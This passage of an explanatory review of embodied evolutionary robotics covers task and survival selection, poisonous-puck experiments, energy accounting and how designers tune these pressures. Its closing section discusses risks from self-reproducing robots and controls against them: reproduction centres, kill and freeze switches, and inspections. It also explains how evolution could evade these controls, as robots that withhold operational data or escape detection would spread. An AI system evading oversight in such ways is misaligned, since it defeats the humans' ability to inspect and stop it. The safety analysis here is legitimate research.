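This balance came from robots that collected both colours, although a population could also have achieved it with some robots collecting only green and others only red. When Haasdijk and colleagues increased the speed penalty so much that robots had to specialise, the exchange rate failed to maintain both kinds of specialist, and most populations ended up concentrating on one colour. *Right on the MONEE* (2013) had reported that the mechanism prevented a complete focus on one task in environments that discouraged robots from doing both, but the later experiment shows that a strong enough penalty can override it.

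The formula suggests why. If an egg holds one green specialist and one red specialist, each has all the credits for its colour, so their scores are nearly equal even if red specialists are rare in the population. Being rare helps a red specialist only if it shares an egg with at least two green ones. If deliveries were as infrequent as in the main experiment, few eggs would have held three genomes. A robot that collects both colours gains an advantage more easily. With 5 pucks of each colour, it beats a green specialist with 10, because it has a third of the egg's green credits and all of its red ones.

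Later work also had trouble getting different specialists to coexist. In *Benefits of Proportionate Selection in Embodied Evolution*, Bredeche, Montanier and Carrignon (2017) report that specialisation depends on a large population and on reproductive isolation, where each group takes its parents mainly from its own members. They also found that selecting parents by rank, or in proportion to score, produced specialists much more successfully than other rules. MONEE already used rank-based selection in 2014, but it did nothing to separate the groups.

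In *Reweighting Rewards in Embodied Evolution to Achieve a Balanced Distribution of Labour*, Bangel and Haasdijk (2017) gave a local advantage to robots that specialised in neglected tasks. This still produced populations of generalists, although the environment severely penalised them. When they combined the new rule with purely environmental selection, they sometimes obtained a balanced population of specialists.

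The exchange rate also makes it harder for a designer to give one task priority. Noskov and colleagues suggested that users could do this by giving extra credits for an urgent task. But when Haasdijk and colleagues made green pucks worth up to 100 times as much as red ones, the robots only slightly favoured green. This follows from the formula if the extra credits enter the egg's totals, because multiplying every robot's green credits by 100 leaves each robot's share of them unchanged. Haasdijk and colleagues see this weak effect as an advantage, since designers don't need to set the rewards for different tasks precisely.

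### Travel first, then pucks

Haasdijk and colleagues also examined when the distance a robot travelled and the number of pucks it collected began to affect how many offspring it had. At the start, neither made much difference. By about 150,000 steps, most robots were driving three or four times the width of the arena in a lifetime, and those that drove less were unlikely to have offspring. Once nearly all the robots travelled far, the number of pucks they collected mattered more than distance.

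To measure this, Haasdijk and colleagues divided each run into intervals of 5,000 steps and looked at the robots whose lifetimes ended in each interval. They sorted these robots into a table with four cells, according to whether they had any offspring and whether they had travelled more or less than the median distance. They made a second table in the same way for pucks. They then applied Fisher's exact test to each table. The test's p-value is the probability, with the row and column totals fixed, of a table at least as uneven as the real one if offspring were unrelated to distance or pucks. They treated a low p-value as a sign of high selection pressure.

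By this measure, the pressure to travel rose first, and the pressure to collect pucks followed almost immediately. From about 200,000 steps until the end of the run, the pressure to collect was the higher of the two. Both peaked at around 300,000 steps, when genome deliveries were levelling off, and then eased. Haasdijk and colleagues think that by this time nearly all the robots travelled far and collected many pucks, so these behaviours gave a robot less of an advantage over the others.

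A p-value is a poor measure of the size of selection pressure because it also depends on the number of robots. Suppose that 12 of 20 robots that travelled far have offspring, compared with 8 of 20 that did not travel far. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.34. With ten times as many robots and the same proportions, 120 of 200 against 80 of 200, the p-value drops to about 0.0001. The link between travelling far and having offspring is equally strong in both cases, since 60% of the far travellers and 40% of the others have offspring.

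A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this uneven if there were no relationship. Haasdijk and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the probability that there is no relationship. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, according to the American Statistical Association's guidance in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016).

This problem is less serious when comparing travel with pucks in the same interval, because both tables contain the same robots. But experiments with different settings can have different numbers of robots in each interval. Shortening the robots' lifetimes, for example, increases that number, which can lower the p-value even if the link to offspring is no stronger.

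The tables also treat a robot with one offspring the same as a robot with five, and a robot just above the median the same as one far above it. Price's covariance takes these differences into account. A follow-up paper, *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, 2015), replaced Fisher's test with Kendall's tau, a correlation coefficient that measures how closely two rankings agree. A higher value means a stronger link, whatever the number of robots.

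Robots that travel further also come across more pucks, so a better statistic alone would not separate the two pressures. Part of the apparent pressure to collect may come from travelling, or vice versa. Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no general conclusion about which pressure was stronger. One way to separate them would be to check whether, among robots that had travelled equally far, those with more pucks had more offspring.

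The pressure to collect became stronger than the pressure to travel, but this doesn't show that robots would put the task ahead of survival if the two conflicted. In this arena, driving around brought robots to both pucks and eggs, and collecting a puck did not shorten their lives. The similar rate of deliveries in the control suggests that robots gave up little or nothing by doing the task. To create a conflict, Haasdijk later made the pucks poisonous, so that each puck a robot collected shortened its remaining life.

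## When doing the task shortens life

In the poisonous-puck experiment Haasdijk published in 2015, each puck a robot collected took away a fixed percentage of its remaining life. This represents tasks that are physically risky or drain the batteries. Avoiding pucks would let a robot live longer and reach more eggs, but collecting them would improve its chances in each egg it reached.

The set-up was otherwise close to the 2014 MONEE experiment. Robots again had an active life of about 2,000 steps and an egg phase of 200, but only one colour of puck counted. Each egg selected its parent by binary tournament, comparing two stored genomes and taking the one whose robot had collected more pucks.

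Haasdijk tested poison levels of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. At 10%, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 900 after one puck and 810 after a second. Because the penalty is a share of the robot's remaining steps, a young robot loses far more steps per puck than an old one. Haasdijk ran each setting 32 times, along with controls in which eggs picked parents at random.

### The robots kept collecting

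In the controls, robots collected few pucks, and they collected fewer when the pucks were more poisonous. Haasdijk concludes that the robots learned to avoid the pucks. This is survival behaviour, since it kept the robots active for longer. It is also good evidence of environmental selection, because these populations had no task and differed only in the level of poison.

With task selection, robots collected more and more pucks as evolution progressed. Even when each puck halved a robot's remaining life, the population collected many more than the controls did with harmless pucks. The total fell as the poison level rose, but Haasdijk attributes at least part of this to the time robots spent as eggs, when they could not collect anything. Robots with shorter active lives spent a larger share of their time as eggs.

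To correct for this, Haasdijk divided the number of pucks each robot collected by the number of steps it was active. This rate reached the same level at every poison level from 0 to 20%. It was visibly lower only at 50%, and the drop there was not dramatic. The correction may slightly overstate collecting at high poison levels. A robot that happens to find several pucks early dies soon afterwards, so its rate is high partly because its life is short.

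The result surprised Haasdijk, because a high puck count helps a genome only if the genome reaches an egg, and a shorter life leaves less time for that. Collecting poisonous pucks shortened a robot's life but evidently helped its genome spread, since the designer had made the eggs copy the genomes of successful collectors.

### Life lost and selection gained

A simplified calculation shows when this exchange pays. Suppose a robot starts with L steps of life, collects pucks at a steady rate of r per step, and loses a fraction q of its remaining life with each one. In every step, it loses one step to the passing of time and, on average, rq times its remaining life to poison. Its remaining life reaches zero after

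active life = ln(1 + rqL) / (rq)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses L = 2,000 and an assumed r of 0.005, which would give a robot ten harmless pucks in a lifetime. It is an illustration and does not use measurements from the experiment.

| Poison level | Active life (steps) | Pucks collected | Eggs reached, relative to a robot that avoids pucks | Advantage needed in each egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
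| 0% | 2,000 | 10.0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1,823 | 9.1 | 91% | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1,622 | 8.1 | 81% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1,386 | 6.9 | 69% | 1.44 |
| 20% | 1,099 | 5.5 | 55% | 1.82 |
| 50% | 717 | 3.6 | 36% | 2.79 |

The formula assumes that the number of eggs a robot reaches is proportional to its active life. At the 20% poison level, a collector reaches 55% as many eggs as an avoider, so it needs 1.82 times the avoider's chance in each egg to leave as many offspring. The formula also assumes that robots collect pucks at a steady rate. If they come across pucks at random moments instead, the average life at the 50% level is closer to 640 steps, but the difference is small at lower poison levels.

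The collector's advantage comes from the tournament, in which the egg draws two genomes and the better one wins. In an egg with n genomes, the best one wins whenever it is drawn, so its chance is 2/n. An average genome has a chance of about 1/n, and the worst has none, because it loses to any genome drawn with it. (If an egg can draw the same genome twice, the best does slightly less well and the worst slightly better.) Random picking would give every genome a chance of 1/n, so the tournament doubles the best one's chance in any egg with at least two genomes.

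A single collector among avoiders would therefore have an advantage of 2 in each egg. This makes up for the lost life at 20% but not at 50%, which resembles what Haasdijk found. However, the match depends on the assumed collecting rate and on every egg holding at least two genomes.

### How many genomes an egg holds

Haasdijk does not report how many genomes the eggs received. In the 2014 experiment, which had the same number of robots and the same lifetimes, Haasdijk and colleagues counted about 40 deliveries per 1,000 steps, which works out to roughly 0.9 genomes per egg.

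The layout of that experiment suggests a higher figure. Robots drove three or four times the width of the arena in a lifetime, or about 115 body lengths during one egg phase, and could deliver a genome from about nine body lengths away. If they drove in straight lines at random, each would have roughly a 2% chance of passing within range of a given egg. With about 91 robots active at any time, each egg would receive about two genomes. Haasdijk and colleagues suggest that with egg phases of 500 steps or more, eggs may come close to choosing from the whole population, which would be hard to explain if they received only 0.9 genomes in 200 steps.

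The difference between one genome and two matters because deliveries are uneven. If genomes reach eggs by chance and the average is 0.9, about 41% of eggs receive none, 37% receive one, and fewer than a quarter receive two or more. For an average of m genomes per egg, a rare collector's advantage over the avoiders around it is

advantage = 2 − m / (e^m − 1)

The second term accounts for eggs that contain only the collector's genome. Multiplying this advantage by the share of eggs a collector reaches gives the number of offspring it leaves for each one an avoider leaves. Collecting spreads if that number is above 1.

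| Poison level | 0.9 genomes per egg | 2 genomes per egg | 5 genomes per egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.38 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| 2% | 1.26 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| 5% | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Collecting would spread only at poison levels up to 5% with 0.9 genomes per egg, or up to 10% with two. Since Haasdijk's robots collected just as readily at 20%, either their eggs held more genomes or the robots collected more slowly than the example assumes. At a collection rate of 0.002, or four harmless pucks in a lifetime, even 0.9 genomes per egg would be just enough at 20%, though not at 50%. Measuring the genomes per egg and the collection rate would show which explanation is right.

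The table describes a single collector among avoiders. When most robots collect instead, an avoider ranks last in every egg it shares and can leave offspring only through eggs that no other genome reaches. With two genomes per egg and 50% poison, it reaches 2.79 times as many eggs as a collector but leaves only 0.87 times as many offspring. Under the same conditions, a rare collector among avoiders leaves only 0.60 times as many offspring as an avoider. Whichever habit is already common therefore tends to stay common, which could help explain why the robots went on collecting so many pucks at 50% poison.

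A robot with a short life also misses fewer eggs when all the other robots have short lives too. If all the robots live for 717 steps instead of 2,000, about 22% of them are eggs at any moment instead of 9%, so each active robot passes eggs more often. In this simple model, each robot then reaches only about 14% fewer eggs in its lifetime, compared with 64% fewer if only its own life were that short. Poison therefore puts a genome at a disadvantage only to the extent that its robot dies earlier than its competitors.

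A robot needs only one more puck than its competitors to win the tournament, because the size of the lead doesn't matter. It can therefore sometimes gain the full advantage of winning by giving up a small part of its life to collect slightly more pucks. Luck weakens this effect, since a slightly better collector will often end up with the lower count.

### Comparing the two pressures

Haasdijk's own explanation is that task selection was simply stronger than environmental selection. To measure both, Haasdijk used Kendall's tau, which compares robots two at a time. A pair agrees if the robot with more pucks also has more offspring, and disagrees if it has fewer. In its simplest form,

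tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if all disagree, and close to 0 if pucks and offspring are unrelated. Suppose four robots collect 2, 4, 6 and 8 pucks and have 0, 1, 0 and 3 offspring. Of the six pairs, four agree, one disagrees, and one is tied because neither robot has any offspring. Tau is (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5.

For the earlier example, in which 12 of 20 far travellers and 8 of 20 other robots have offspring, this formula gives about 0.10. It gives the same value with ten times as many robots.

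Haasdijk calculated tau for all the controllers that finished their lives within each interval of 5,000 steps. In the runs with task selection, tau related offspring to pucks. It started low, peaked, then levelled off once collecting was well established. In the controls, where pucks did not affect the choice of parents, tau related offspring to the distance a robot had travelled, and stayed at about 0.1. Tau for pucks was clearly higher than this at poison levels up to 20%, but only slightly higher at 50%. Haasdijk concludes that even a small difference in pressure can let one kind of selection outweigh the other.

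The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures describe different behaviours in different runs. The distance a robot covers in its life depends on its speed as well as its lifespan. A tau of 0.1 for distance therefore doesn't show how much a robot gained from a long life, or how strongly the poison favoured avoiding pucks.

The tau for pucks already accounts for the poison's harm, because a robot's number of offspring reflects both the eggs it missed by dying early and the tournaments it won. A positive tau means that robots with more pucks left more offspring despite the poison, so tau doesn't have to exceed 0.1 for collecting to spread. But tau could also be positive without any task selection, because robots that drive further find more pucks and meet more eggs.

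Ties also pull the simplest form of tau towards zero, even if selection is equally strong. Robots leave one offspring each on average, so many pairs must have the same number. Poisoned robots probably have more ties in their puck counts as well, because they collect fewer pucks. Other forms of tau correct for ties, but Haasdijk doesn't say which form the analysis used.

A better comparison would measure speed, lifespan and pucks in the same runs and relate each to offspring while holding the others constant. Another useful control would shorten robots' lives by the same amounts but at random, regardless of what they collected. The main result does not depend on tau, though. At the same poison levels, populations with task selection kept collecting pucks, while populations whose parents were chosen at random avoided them.

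### Limits of the poison test

The robots could not have weighed their work against their remaining life. Their controllers' only inputs were the puck and obstacle sensors and two constants. The controllers had no memory, so the robots could not track their age, the number of pucks they had collected or the time they had left. The experiment shows which of two pressures shaped a population, but not what an agent would do if it knew that its task was shortening its life.

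A sense of age would have made other strategies possible. Haasdijk notes that the robots could not learn to start collecting pucks later in life. Collecting a puck early shortens a robot's life the most, but it also raises the count that the robot takes to every later egg. If the robot waits, it loses little life, but most of its deliveries are already over. It is hard to predict whether robots that could start later would have collected more or less.

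The poison was also a relatively mild stand-in for physical danger, because a robot always had some life left however many pucks it collected. At the collecting rate assumed earlier, the average life is 717 steps when each puck halves the remaining life, but it would be about 397 steps if each puck instead had a 50% chance of killing the robot immediately.

When a robot died, only its controller was replaced, and the robot was ready to work again 200 steps later, however the old controller had behaved. If collecting had damaged the robots, the population would have shrunk, leaving fewer robots to do the work and exchange genomes. Bredeche and colleagues cite Haasdijk's experiment when they warn that evolution has to balance pursuing the objective against maintaining an environment where evolution can continue. The experiment tested only part of this problem, because no robot was ever permanently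 lost.

Haasdijk also tested only one selection rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal when the task shortens life, although Noskov and colleagues had called it an "incidental" part of MONEE's design. In an egg with two genomes, a tournament between them doubles the better one's chance compared with random picking. The rank-based rule of 2014 picks the better genome two times out of three, which multiplies its chance by only 1.33. In the example, that is too little to make collecting worthwhile even at 10% poison. Always picking the best of n genomes would multiply its chance by n, so three genomes per egg would make collecting worthwhile at 50% poison.

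Stronger selection worked well for Fernández Pérez and colleagues, and it might also help when the task shortens life. But testing only one selection rule cannot show how much poison a population would tolerate if selection were weaker or stronger.

### When pucks lengthen life

A later experiment reversed the effect of the pucks by giving robots extra lifetime for each one they collected (Haasdijk, 2016, *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance*). The robots chose partners at random, without comparing task scores, so puck collecting could spread only through its effect on survival and mating.

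The robots learned to collect pucks, but increasing the extra lifetime they received as a reward reduced task performance in every setting tested.

Haasdijk gives two reasons. Longer lives left robots with fewer opportunities to spread their genomes, and larger rewards weakened selection when those opportunities arose. Haasdijk concludes that high rewards overemphasised one aspect of behaviour and so kept evolution from exploring others.

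If these robots also had an egg phase of 200 steps, doubling every robot's active life from 2,000 to 4,000 steps would cut the share of robots that are eggs at any moment from about 9% to 5%, leaving fewer opportunities. Longer lives also mean fewer generations in the same time, so selection has fewer chances to act. Poison has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a population with 50% poison would go through about 2.4 times as many generations as one with harmless pucks, which may have helped the poisoned robots learn the task.

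The 2016 experiment is consistent with the result with poisonous pucks. Collecting pucks also helped the robots survive, so the experiment could not show whether survival or the task wins when they conflict. But it limits how far the earlier result can be generalised. Environmental selection alone led robots to collect pucks, so the tau of about 0.1 in the 2015 controls does not show that such selection is too weak to matter much for a task. The effect of a puck on lifetime is also a poor guide to the strength of selection, since larger rewards led to less collecting. The trend between 0 and 50% poison therefore can't be extended to harsher penalties, or to robots with much longer lives, without testing them.

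## Tuning the balance between task and survival

The balance between task selection and environmental selection depends on settings that every designer must choose, including the poison level, the exchange rate between tasks, how far a robot can broadcast its genome, how long it works before becoming an egg, how much food the arena contains and how strictly robots choose parents. Each setting affects the balance only within limits.

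### Range, egg time and lifetime

In their 2014 study of MONEE, Haasdijk and colleagues varied the communication range, the egg time and the lifetime. For each setting, they again used Fisher's exact test to measure the pressure to travel and the pressure to collect pucks.

At the shortest range, selection pressure built up slowly and stayed much lower than at a medium range. It rose faster and higher at longer ranges, but the gains shrank above about 30 pixels on the simulator's map. Judging by the size of the arena, 30 pixels is nearly ten robot lengths, close to the standard range of about nine.

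The number of genomes per egg probably explains this, because task selection can occur only in an egg that holds at least two. If genomes arrive at random and eggs receive 0.9 on average, 23% of eggs hold at least two. If each doubling of the range also doubles that average, the share rises to 54% after the first doubling, 87% after the second and 99% after the third. Extending the range further adds almost no eggs in which task selection can occur.

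A very long range would also remove part of the environmental selection, because a robot gains nothing by travelling if its genome reaches every egg. Broadcasting further uses more energy too. In the model that Steyven and colleagues used to study the energy demands of communication, each broadcast uses a fixed amount of energy plus an amount proportional to the square of its range.

Egg time affected the pressure to collect pucks only temporarily. Longer egg phases raised its peak, at around 300,000 steps, but by the end of the runs the pressure had settled at a similar level for every egg time. Increasing egg time from 500 to 1,000 steps didn't raise the peak further, perhaps because eggs were already receiving genomes from most of the population.

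Waiting as an egg also takes time away from work. With an active life of 2,000 steps, robots spend 9% of their time as eggs if the egg phase lasts 200 steps, 20% if it lasts 500 and 33% if it lasts 1,000. A long egg phase might be worth the lost time early on, when the robots still have to learn the task, and a designer could shorten it once they have. Haasdijk and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

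Lifetime had the largest effect. Longer lives greatly reduced the selection pressure to collect pucks, but affected the pressure to travel much less. When Haasdijk and colleagues halved the lifetime, the p-value for pucks fell by orders of magnitude, which they interpreted as a huge rise in selection pressure.

Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because shorter lives put more robots into each table, about 417 instead of 227 per 5,000 steps. If 60% of the better collectors and 40% of the others have offspring in both cases, the extra robots alone lower the p-value from about 0.004 to about 0.00007. They lower it more when the link is stronger, which could also explain some of the difference between pucks and distance.

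Haasdijk and colleagues suggest that robots that seek out pucks are easier to tell apart from robots that run over them by accident when lives are short, though a longer life should give a more reliable count of how well a robot collects. Haasdijk's 2016 experiment is better evidence that shorter lives help the task. Robots in it collected less when the rewards of extra lifetime were larger, although they chose parents without comparing scores. Shorter lives probably help by an unknown amount, but they must still be long enough for a robot to find a puck and then an egg.

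Haasdijk and colleagues report selection pressure for all three settings but not the number of pucks collected, so their measurements can't show which combination would get the most work done.

### How much food, and in what form

Food affects environmental selection more directly. In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm* (2016), Steyven, Hart and Paechter varied the number of energy tokens in an arena from 0 to 1,300 and the value of each token from 0 to 1,400 units, both in steps of 50. They tested each combination with populations of 50, 75 and 100 simulated robots, 2,349 settings in total. They ran each setting only five times to save computing time, and they acknowledge that this is few for such a noisy experiment.

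Each robot started with 500 units of energy and could live for up to 2,500 steps. It used 0.5 units per step at rest, up to 0.5 more when moving, and a little for each genome it sent or received. A robot that found no food therefore lasted at most 1,000 steps. The robots ran a version of mEDEA that favoured parents with a better energy balance than their neighbours, so the results do not come from environmental selection alone.

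Steyven and colleagues then plotted the median energy balance at the end of the runs, meaning the energy a robot had gained minus what it had used since its controller started. The map had four regions:

| Region | Energy balance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None left to measure | Most random first controllers spun on the spot, found too little food and died out within a few generations |
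| Deficit | Below zero | Some robots lasted to the end of the run, but they used more energy than they found |
| Balance | Zero | Robots found just enough energy to pay for moving and communicating |
| Surplus | Above zero | Robots easily found more than they needed |

Within the deficit region, adding food at first made the median balance worse. Near extinction, the few surviving robots shared the food. With slightly more food, more robots survived and each had less. The balance improved only when food became plentiful enough for robots to benefit from better foraging. A designer who looked only at the surviving robots' energy could therefore mistake a nearly extinct population for a healthier one.

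Steyven and colleagues recommend the balance region for experiments that add a task or learning. Robots there can survive but still benefit from finding energy more efficiently. With a large energy surplus, a new survival skill would make little difference to a robot's chances, so researchers could conclude little from its absence in the population.

The total amount of energy does not determine how the robots behave. Steyven and colleagues compared three settings in the balance region with similar totals. These are the medians for 100 robots:

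| Tokens | Value of each | Total energy | Age of robots (steps) | Steps per new genome received | Broadcasts per new genome received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,150 | 230,000 | 667 | 50 | 21 |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 929 | 41 | 20 |
| 1,150 | 200 | 230,000 | 1,059 | 37 | 15 |

When tokens were few but valuable, robots died younger and took longer to receive each new genome. They also made more broadcasts per new genome, which suggests that they kept meeting the same neighbours. Steyven and colleagues think the robots may have travelled in small groups towards the same rare tokens. Where low-value tokens lay everywhere, the robots seem to have moved more randomly and met a wider range of other robots.

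Robots had received roughly 13 different genomes with rare tokens and 29 with common ones, estimated by dividing age by steps per new genome. The form of the food therefore affects task selection too, because a robot that can compare 29 genomes has a much better chance of finding one that does the task well. Each setting had five runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

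A map of this kind applies only to the arena and algorithm that produced it. *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Steyven, 2017) redraws it for an arena that also contained harmful tokens, each of which took 400 units from a robot. To break even, the population needed about 300 tokens instead of 200 when each was worth 1,150 units. With 1,150 tokens, each had to be worth about 425 units instead of 200.

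*An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (Steyven, Hart and Paechter, 2017) used three settings from the new balance region, with 30 runs each. The tokens came in two colours, one beneficial and one harmful. In some runs, the colours swapped roles every 5,000 or 15,000 steps. Each robot had a number for each colour that changed how its controller perceived tokens of that colour. Robots could inherit these numbers, adjust them after eating, or do both.

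When the colours never swapped, inherited numbers alone raised the beneficial share of collected tokens to between 53% and 57%. When they did swap, this share fell to just under half, because the population had inherited preferences that were now wrong. Robots that inherited the numbers and also adjusted them during life reached 51% to 52% after swaps, but only if tokens were fairly common. With rare tokens, they did no better than robots that could not tell the colours apart. The improvements are small, but the results show that a population can have enough energy to survive and still have too few experiences to learn from.

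### How strictly robots choose parents

A designer can also strengthen task selection by making robots stricter about whose genome they adopt. Fernández Pérez and colleagues compared four rules for doing this and concluded that stricter selection gave better results. Their formulas support a more limited conclusion. This is the chance that the best genome in a store becomes the parent:

| Rule | 2 genomes | 5 genomes | 10 genomes |
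|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Rank-based | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| Binary tournament | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Always the best | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fernández Pérez and colleagues treat the tournament as the weakest of the three rules that use scores, but by these figures it is stricter than rank-based selection. Rank-based selection still did better in the foraging task, where most of its runs reached the target of 80% of the highest score in any run and most tournament runs did not. Always picking the best genome clearly worked best, and random picking worked worst. Between these extremes, stricter selection did not reliably lead to better foraging.

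Random picking still led to some improvement, because robots that travelled in search of mates ran over food by chance. Fernández Pérez and colleagues saw no attraction to the food in these robots. Robots that had evolved under the other three rules steered towards it, so task selection had made them use their food sensors.

The strictness of selection makes no difference to a robot with only one genome in its store. Strict selection can also fail when scores are unreliable, since under the strictest rule a robot always adopts the highest-scoring genome, even if that score came from luck. Fernández Pérez and colleagues note that both of their tasks were fairly simple and suggest testing tasks with deceptive scores, where early gains lead away from the best solution.

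The same method can strengthen selection for survival. Hart, Steyven and Paechter (2015), in *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness*, gave each robot a score for how well it maintained its energy compared with the robots in range:

relative energy = (own energy balance − average balance in range) / standard deviation of balances in range

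A robot with a balance of 300 scores 1 if the robots in range average 100 with a standard deviation of 200, and −1 if they average 500 with the same standard deviation. The score needs no central computer, but a mediocre robot can score well in a weak group.

Hart and colleagues used the score in two ways. In the first, robots sent it with their genomes, and receivers preferred parents with high scores. In the second, receivers picked parents at random, but the score determined either how often or how far each robot broadcast. A robot at or below the local average did not broadcast, and one that was two standard deviations above it broadcast all the time or over the full range. A robot with a score of 1 broadcast half the time, or over about 71% of the full range, which covers half the area.

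They tested these rules on 100 simulated robots with 800 food tokens, running each version 30 times for 500 generations. Both uses of the score improved on plain mEDEA and helped the robots maintain their energy. But the advantage of restricting broadcasts disappeared when Steyven and colleagues later made broadcasting use energy.

Hart and colleagues wanted robots to have spare energy so that they could later do useful work, but their experiments contained no separate task. A score for energy makes survival an objective in its own right. If a designer combined the energy score with a task score, the robots might put their extra energy into the task or avoid work that used it up.

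### Reporting work and persistence separately

A single score that combines task performance and survival can hide which of the two a population has given up. A robot that works hard and dies early may score the same as one that lasts a long time and does little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, propose measuring persistence with an explicit energy account, reported alongside task performance. They use "embodied evolution" more broadly, for any evolution that involves a robot's body as well as its controller, and their robots do not exchange genomes.

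In their method, each robot has an energy reserve:

next reserve = current reserve − power used × length of step + energy gained

The power used includes the power needed to move the joints, a constant draw while switched on, and a maintenance draw that grows with the size of the body. Survival time is how long the reserve stays above zero, up to a fixed limit.

Xie and colleagues applied this to a simulated robot arm that had to reach a series of targets among obstacles. Every target it reached added a fixed amount of energy. One version had a fixed body, and only its controller could improve. In the second, the search also improved the body, but the body could not change during a trial. In the third, the body could change to a limited extent while the arm was working. These are the averages over five runs in an easier and a harder environment:

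| Environment | Arm | Targets reached | Survival time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Fixed body | 4.0 | 4.61 |
| Easier | Body improved beforehand | 4.0 | 3.98 |
| Easier | Body changes during the trial | 4.0 | 4.11 |
| Harder | Fixed body | 2.8 | 3.48 |
| Harder | Body improved beforehand | 2.4 | 3.15 |
| Harder | Body changes during the trial | 4.0 | 4.86 |

In the easier environment, all three arms scored the same on the task, reaching four targets in every run, but the arm with the fixed body lasted 16% longer than the one whose body had been improved beforehand. In the harder environment, the arm that could change its body reached the most targets and lasted longest. Xie and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the settings and does not show that one kind of arm is generally better.

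A wheeled robot showed the opposite problem. When Xie and colleagues included the maintenance cost, it reached an average of 3.2 targets in the easier environment and lasted 3.4 seconds. Without this cost, it reached only 0.2 targets but ran for the full 20 seconds allowed. By survival time alone, the robot that did almost no work would have been the better one. The comparison also shows that survival time depends heavily on which costs the experimenter counts.

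In the arm experiment, work and survival did not conflict because reaching targets was the only way to gain energy. The experiment also leaves out any energy used to obtain that gain beyond what the arm used to reach the target. Xie and colleagues point out that a robot searching for a charger has to subtract the energy it uses in the search from the energy it gains.

Survival time alone is not enough to judge robots that exchange controllers, because a long-lived robot may leave no copies of its controller. A useful report would give the work done per active step, the length of active life and the number of copies left. In Haasdijk's poison experiment, for example, the robots would have seemed to be growing less willing to collect if only the total number of pucks had been reported.

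### Who may copy, when and how many

All of these settings change how many copies a behaviour is likely to leave. A designer can also restrict copying directly by deciding which robots may reproduce, when, and how many offspring they may have.

In the experiments described so far, a successful genome could take over the population but couldn't enlarge it. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) discuss future systems in which physical objects reproduce, such as robots that build robots. They warn of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, possibly with new and unwanted features. This danger is still some way off for robots. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve.

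*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes three risks. Robots could multiply until they used up space, energy or raw materials. They could become superior to humans and start arranging human life, even with good intentions. They could also evolve behaviour that helps with their task but harms people, such as dismantling houses for the stones. This last risk comes from selecting for the task, so giving the task more weight and survival less doesn't necessarily make a population safer.

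The two papers propose several controls, and most of them would make the robots less adaptable.

**Isolation.** The 2012 paper discusses keeping evolving systems in secure enclosures, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. This would rule out uses that require freedom of movement, such as robot companions or medical robots inside the body. The population would also adapt to its enclosure, and its behaviour might fail elsewhere, as controllers evolved in a simulator can fail on real robots.

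In the 2021 proposal, robots could reproduce only at one or a few central reproduction centres. Staff there could count the robots, limit daily production, test each new robot before release and shut the process down. This would slow evolution. The 100 robots in the 2014 MONEE experiment started about 45 new controllers per 1,000 steps. If a centre had approved only five per 1,000 steps, replacing all 100 controllers once would have taken 20,000 steps instead of about 2,200. Robots working far away might also fail to get their genomes to the centre, so the population could lose behaviour suited to distant places.

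However, central control can help the task, as it did in the imaginary pen with the pucks. A centre that collected all genomes and scores would also remove the advantage of meeting many other robots, and so remove much of the environmental selection.

A kill switch shuts the whole system down. The robots can keep adapting until someone uses it, but the population's evolved behaviour is then lost unless someone has stored the genomes. The 2012 paper also describes a freeze switch, which would stop evolution once the robots had the required properties but let them go on working. Frozen robots would have the same weakness as conventionally evolved ones, which is that they no longer adapt. Someone would also have to recognise the right moment to freeze them.

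People could steer evolution by hand, either by choosing the parents, as animal breeders do, or by editing the genomes directly. This lets evolution continue in a direction people have approved. But it requires constant attention, and robots are most likely to need to adapt on their own where people can't easily supervise them.

Designers could try to give robots a built-in value against reproducing outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues note that mutation could alter such a value, so they suggest combining unchangeable values with adaptable features and checking every new robot. The unchangeable values could not improve, and strict checks would probably also reject some robots whose unusual behaviour was harmless or useful.

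**Prediction.** Simulations could show people where evolution is heading and when to intervene. This approach restricts the robots least, but in 2021 Eiben and colleagues considered realistic predictions of such a process out of reach. They add that predictions, like weather forecasts, can be useful without being accurate in every detail.

Evolution can also undermine the controls. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but more realistic that they would stop sharing data about their operation. They propose a compulsory recorder like the one in an aircraft. If robots that shared less data were stopped less often, they would leave more copies, and the behaviour would spread without any robot wanting to escape.

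A simple calculation shows how strict an inspection has to be. If harmless robots always pass, a harmful trait spreads when

copies left without inspection, relative to harmless robots × share that pass inspection > 1

Suppose the trait doubles a robot's number of copies. If 40% of the robots with the trait pass inspection, the net factor is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the trait dies out. If a mutation makes the trait harder to detect, so that 70% pass, the factor rises to 1.4 and this version spreads. An inspection that works at first can therefore select for harmful behaviour that it fails to detect. Inspectors would have to keep changing their tests, which Eiben and colleagues compare to an arms race.

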